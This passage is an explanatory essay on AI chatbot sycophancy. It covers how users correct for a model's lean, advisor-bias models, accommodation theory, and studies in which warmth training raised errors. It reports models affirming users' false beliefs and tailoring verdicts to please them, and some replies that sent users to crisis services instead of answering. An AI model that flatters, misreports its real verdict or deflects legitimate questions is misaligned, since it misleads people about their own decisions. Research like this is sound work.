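Regular users may also just give AI advice more weight, since they found the conversations more useful. The results for the more sycophantic version partly test this. If infrequent users underestimated how far chatbots lean, they should have converged less than regular users with this version too, but both groups converged by about 0.03. Greater weight would explain this better, because the weight a user gives a message matters little when an unexpected lean almost cancels the information in it. The estimates for the two groups are too imprecise to show which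 explanation is right.

A user can also notice a lean without discounting it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. GPT-5.5 affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. People noticed the difference and rated the AI more inclined to agree with and reassure them. They also rated it more trustworthy, and the more an advisor of either kind agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was.

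Average donations were £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The averages also don't show whether the AI made people's donations more similar or more different, because an AI that made generous people more generous and thrifty people more thrifty might leave the average unchanged.

The experiment also shows how hard it can be to judge an advisor's lean from inside a conversation. When advising users, GPT-5.5 suggested an average donation of £37, almost the same as human advisors did. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly to decide, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An advisor has good reason to move toward a user's preferences on a question about her own money and values, but a user who heard "£37" had no way to tell how far the model had moved.

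### Do other models lean as far?

The experiment used only two chatbots, but Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Judged by the share of supporting arguments, 73.5% of the 102 were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the other version. On this measure, models have become neither more nor less sycophantic since 2024.

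If the lean is roughly constant across models, what users learn about one chatbot should help them interpret another. Users rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. However, the comparison of models covers only their first replies, and a lean may grow as a conversation goes on.

### Closer together or closer to the truth

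Two listeners can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose sales will be 1,000 units a month, but the advisor's research overstates them by 300. The founder and her partner both know the advisor's lean and correct for it, so the gap between their estimates still halves. The founder's estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,250, further from the truth, but her partner's rises from 800 to 1,050, which is closer to the truth despite the faulty research.

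An advisor can bring people's opinions closer together without having any evidence. If a chatbot told every user to be a little less extreme, users who followed its advice would converge. But its replies would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would depend only on what each user already thought.

The seven decisions with correct answers are therefore better evidence that the chatbot informed people. On these, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which convergence alone would not guarantee. Convergence was also stronger when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on these seven decisions, when it mentioned a number close to the correct answer. It was no stronger when conversations were longer or the chatbot asked more questions, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the convergence.

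The more sycophantic version may have helped less. Error fell by 0.10 with that version, but by only 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between decisions, and the adjusted reduction could be due to chance.

All seven problems gave participants the information they needed. For instance, a person or a chatbot could work out the tax bill by applying the stated tax rates. But nobody can calculate from a founder's prompt whether her product will cover its costs. For the other 23 decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, no correct answer was available. People became more certain that they had chosen well, but this could have been because they had considered more arguments or because the chatbot had reassured them.

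Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts, where people's identities are at stake. The conversations in their study were also short, while the simulated users who became certain of false claims talked to their chatbots for up to 100 rounds. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), the context that builds up over long conversations can make a model start mirroring the user's views. A user who learned from short conversations how much a chatbot leans toward her views would then correct too little in long ones, and would mistake the remaining lean for evidence that she was right.

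## Matching the listener's manner while keeping the verdict independent

An advisor can suit his client without making her correct for bias in his verdict if he adapts only his manner, such as his vocabulary, pace, examples and warmth. Suppose a founder is 70% confident that her product will cover its costs, while her co-founder, who keeps the accounts, puts the chance at 30%. They consult the advisor separately, and his research counts 2 to 1 against the product.

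The advisor tells the founder, "Your early customers love this, and I can see why you're excited. But too few of them come back for a second order. Going only by my research, I'd give it a one in three chance of covering its costs." He tells the co-founder, "Repeat orders are running at 12%, and you need about 20% to break even. Going only by my research, the probability that it covers its costs is 33%."

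Both replies contain the same finding and verdict, so both listeners should halve their odds. The founder goes from 70% to 54%, and the co-founder from 30% to 18%. They still disagree because they started far apart.

His manner does no harm if two conditions hold. The listener can tell from the reply what his verdict is, and he would have given the same verdict to a listener with the opposite view. Write D for the verdict and M for the manner. If he chooses his manner by considering only the verdict and the listener's view V, then

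P(D, M | H, V) = P(D | H) × P(M | D, V)

and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(M | D, V), which leaves the likelihood ratio of the verdict alone.

An advisor can break the first condition by being too gentle. Suppose he is right 80% of the time and never changes a verdict, but he softens bad news so much that the founder mistakes one "no" in four for a "yes". She then hears a "yes" about 85% of good products and 40% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls from 4 to 2.1. An advisor with a pleasing rate of 0.25 would have the same effect.

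An advisor can confirm each listener's opinion without saying anything false. Suppose he thinks a plan has a one in three chance of success. If he tells the hopeful founder that "there's a real chance it will work" and her doubtful co-founder that "it will probably fail", both statements are accurate, but each listener hears her own view confirmed. The founder would expose this if she asked twice, once sounding hopeful and once doubtful, and compared the verdicts while ignoring the tone. A comparison with a business she knows may help her understand a finding, but if the advisor quotes only the trial customers who share her opinion, he has changed the evidence she sees.

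If the advisor's manner used to reveal how strong his evidence was, adapting it to the founder's mood can also deprive her of information. Suppose the earlier advisor, whose research came out strongly or weakly for or against the product, says only yes or no, but sounds sure when his evidence is strong and hesitant when it is weak. With $100,000 to gain or lose, his advice is worth $10,000 to the founder, because she can tell a serious objection from a slight one. If he matches her mood instead, she can no longer tell them apart, and his advice is worth only $5,000. He can make up for this by saying how strong his evidence is.

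Fitting the words to the listener can make advice more informative, because she learns nothing from a report she can't follow. An advisor who is right 80% of the time gives the founder 0.236 bits on average. If she can't understand his jargon half the time, whatever his verdict, she gets only 0.118 bits, about as much as from a plain speaker who is right 72% of the time. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, cite an observation that doctors mix specialised jargon with vague, abstract statements, which can leave patients less certain about their own condition and give doctors more control over them.

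### How much accommodation people like

Social psychologists have studied how people adapt to each other in conversation since the early 1970s, when Howard Giles began to develop communication accommodation theory. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) describes its two main strategies. In convergence, a speaker becomes more like the person he is talking to, for instance in accent, speech rate, pauses or smiling. In divergence, he accentuates the differences. John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, converged during the 1973 Watergate hearings by matching the formality of the senators who questioned him. Adults learning Welsh diverged by broadening their Welsh accents in reply to a very English-sounding interviewer who called Welsh a dying language.

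According to the theory, speakers converge partly to win approval, since people like those who resemble them, and partly to be understood, since a shared style makes understanding easier. The desire for approval could lead an advisor to change his verdict as well as his accent, but the desire to be understood gives him no reason to change his verdict.

People can match a listener's style while refusing to agree on substance. Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking assistant instead. But their theory doesn't separate manner from substance, since it lists opinions alongside posture and speech rate as features on which people converge.

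Accommodation theorists hold that the optimal level of convergence depends on what the listener expects. According to Giles and Ogay, listeners may distrust a foreigner who speaks their language like a native. In one of their examples, a Swiss student who assumes that African Americans are outgoing becomes very expressive when talking to one, and the listener finds her behaviour exaggerated and artificial.

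Giles and Smith (1979), in *Accommodation theory*, tested whether more convergence is always better. Their speaker converged toward the listeners in pronunciation, speech rate, content, or a combination of these. Listeners welcomed some convergence but reacted poorly when the speaker converged on all three at once.

This result concerns how much listeners like a speaker, and they may like him for reasons unrelated to what they learn. The clearest case is convergence on content, where a speaker might explain things his audience doesn't know, which would make him more informative, or say what they already think, which would make him less informative. Listeners could enjoy both, so the level of convergence that makes an advisor most liked may differ from the level that helps a listener learn most.

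It still matters whether a client likes her advisor, because she may stop listening to him if he seems false. Giles and Ogay report that people judge convergence partly by the motives they see behind it. If clients could generally tell when an advisor adapted his verdicts to please them, he would lose their trust by doing so and would have a reason to avoid it.

### Whether agreeing costs an advisor trust

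Experiments with chatbots suggest that people penalise agreement mainly when something else gives it away. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. One version adapted its stance, giving only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while another gave both sides to everyone. Each version was either complimentary or neutral in manner. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, and the researchers checked whether those who had begun with an opinion still held it at least as strongly:

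| Chatbot | Perceived authenticity | Opinion held or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, adapted its stance | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, gave both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral, adapted its stance | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, gave both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreeing with people made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced their trust in it, but made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased their trust. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed with him without praising him attributed the agreement to his arguments: "I think I was making good points".

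Each authenticity rating has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither difference is reliable by itself. The experiment supports only the claim that compliments changed the effect of agreement (p = 0.033). Participants also hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The chatbot that gave both sides never reached a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an advisor who reached an independent one.

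If the pattern is real, flattery gives listeners a reason to trust a reply less. If a company removed the compliments from its assistant's replies but left the verdicts unchanged, the replies would sound more trustworthy without being more informative.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people trusted an AI more when it agreed with them than when it disapproved. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers, written in either a warm, casual style or a machine-like one. Those who read a reply that took their side trusted both the AI's competence and its morals about 6% more. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds,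 and the differences were 8% and 9%.

For these live conversations, the researchers had told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Neither chatbot's verdict depended on who had been right, so both verdicts had a likelihood ratio of 1. The result shows that people trust automatic approval more than automatic condemnation. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

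This difference in design may explain most of the conflict with Sun and Wang, whose participants compared agreement with balance. The two studies do agree on one point. In the experiment with four disputes, taking the reader's side raised moral trust by 0.57 points less, on a scale from 0 to 7, when the reply was warm. Warmth and agreement together may have looked less sincere than agreement alone.

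The style of the reply made no significant difference to what people concluded about the dispute. Whether the reply sounded like a friend or a machine, people it sided with rated their own behaviour about two points higher on a seven-point scale than people it criticised. A founder who worries only about gushing assistants would therefore miss much of the problem.

Distrust didn't protect people either. In a third experiment, the researchers told some of 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but a reply that took their side influenced them just as much. In all the experiments, participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair". According to an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, they used such terms about as often for the critical AI.

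Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, as one would expect if people judge a source by how well it matches their own opinions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about "blindness to sycophantic AI".

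Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots, while one-sided facts explained why they became more extreme and more certain. Supporting arguments also mattered more than flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. So an advisor who is kind to the founder but tells her both the good and the bad news should do her much less harm than a curt one who leaves out the bad news.

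Trust can fall when sycophancy leads to factual mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model's help. Those given a sycophantic model, which went along with false statements, relied on it only 58% of the time and afterwards said they trusted it less. Those given the ordinary model came to trust it more. People can sometimes recognise a factual error, but the founder can't check a verdict on her product until her sales figures come in, so she can't count on becoming suspicious before then. She also can't count on other users to stop using sycophantic assistants, because Conlon and Schwardmann's users were only slightly less keen to return to the more sycophantic chatbot.

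### Training a model to be warm

Training a language model to be kinder may accidentally change its verdicts, whereas a human advisor can decide to be kinder without changing his mind about the product. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep their meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

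The researchers tried to make sure that the training data changed only in manner, but the warm models' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When a user said she was sad, their error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models'. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that she thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells her she is right.

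Sycophancy explains only part of the increase in errors. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and about 7 points higher when users stated no belief. So roughly 4 of the 11 points came from following the user, and the other 7 from less accurate knowledge or reporting of the facts. In the simple model of a pleasing advisor, warmth training lowered the accuracy q and raised the pleasing rate α.

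Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations. People who sound warm may also tend to avoid contradicting others, so models trained on human conversations learn the two habits together. Alternatively, people who rate models' replies may have rewarded warmth over correctness. To test whether the training process itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

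Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that a cold style is not the same as an unchanged one. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm versions, and on versions whose tone suited the subject. Averaging their scores on the three question sets about general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine gives:

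| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 66% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 67% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

Most of the loss appears without added warmth. Llama and Qwen scored another point or two lower with warm replies than with the original ones, while DeepSeek did better. Shi and colleagues conclude that these models got worse mainly because the training conversations were unlike the test questions.

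The two results can both be right, because the models differ in size. Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold training only on larger models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters. Their own small Llama was the only one of the five to lose general knowledge after warmth training, which suggests that any further training easily damages small models. No large model was trained on the original replies, so it is hard to tell how much of the large models' loss came from warmth and how much the cold style helped.

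Shi and colleagues' experiment also can't settle whether warmth makes models more sycophantic, because their models already sided with users on matters of opinion more than 90% of the time. Llama did so in 96% of cases both before and after warm training, so its rate had little room to rise.

In a second experiment, the models were trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This avoided most of the general damage, but consistent warmth still lowered honesty scores. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, DeepSeek's from 68% to 55% and Qwen's from 31% to 22%. When the tone varied by subject, with firm replies to users who pressed an opinion and warm ones to users who wanted emotional support, Llama's score fell by only 8 points and DeepSeek's by 6, while Qwen's rose by 20. The test had only 125 questions,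 so the smaller differences may be chance. GPT-4o wrote the warm and varied replies separately, so they may have differed in substance as well as tone. Even with the varied tone, Llama sided with users about 90% of the time.

Instructions can sometimes stop a warm tone from making a model less accurate, without any training. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm throughout lowered its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%. It did best when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. But the effects varied by model. Telling Llama to be warm throughout raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65% and halved its medical reasoning score.

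A model may also respond to a user's feelings instead of her question. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes just referred people to crisis services. Such a reply may be well meant, but it gives the user no verdict. However, emotional messages made the models in that study slightly less likely to side with users, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm models and the originals.

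The link between niceness and sycophancy varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters in more and less agreeable roles. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 became much more sycophantic in agreeable roles, but the effect was far weaker in GPT-OSS 20B and absent or reversed in some models. If the link were unavoidable, it should have appeared in all 13.

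Whether a model can match a listener's manner and keep its verdict independent may depend on what the company training it rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pressure toward sycophancy during training to the instructions given to the model that grades the replies. Instructions to reward only warmth give the grader no basis for marking down a warm reply that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The advisor's replies to the founder and her co-founder would also be suitable examples, since a model could learn from them to adapt its tone to the listener while keeping the one-in-three figure the same.
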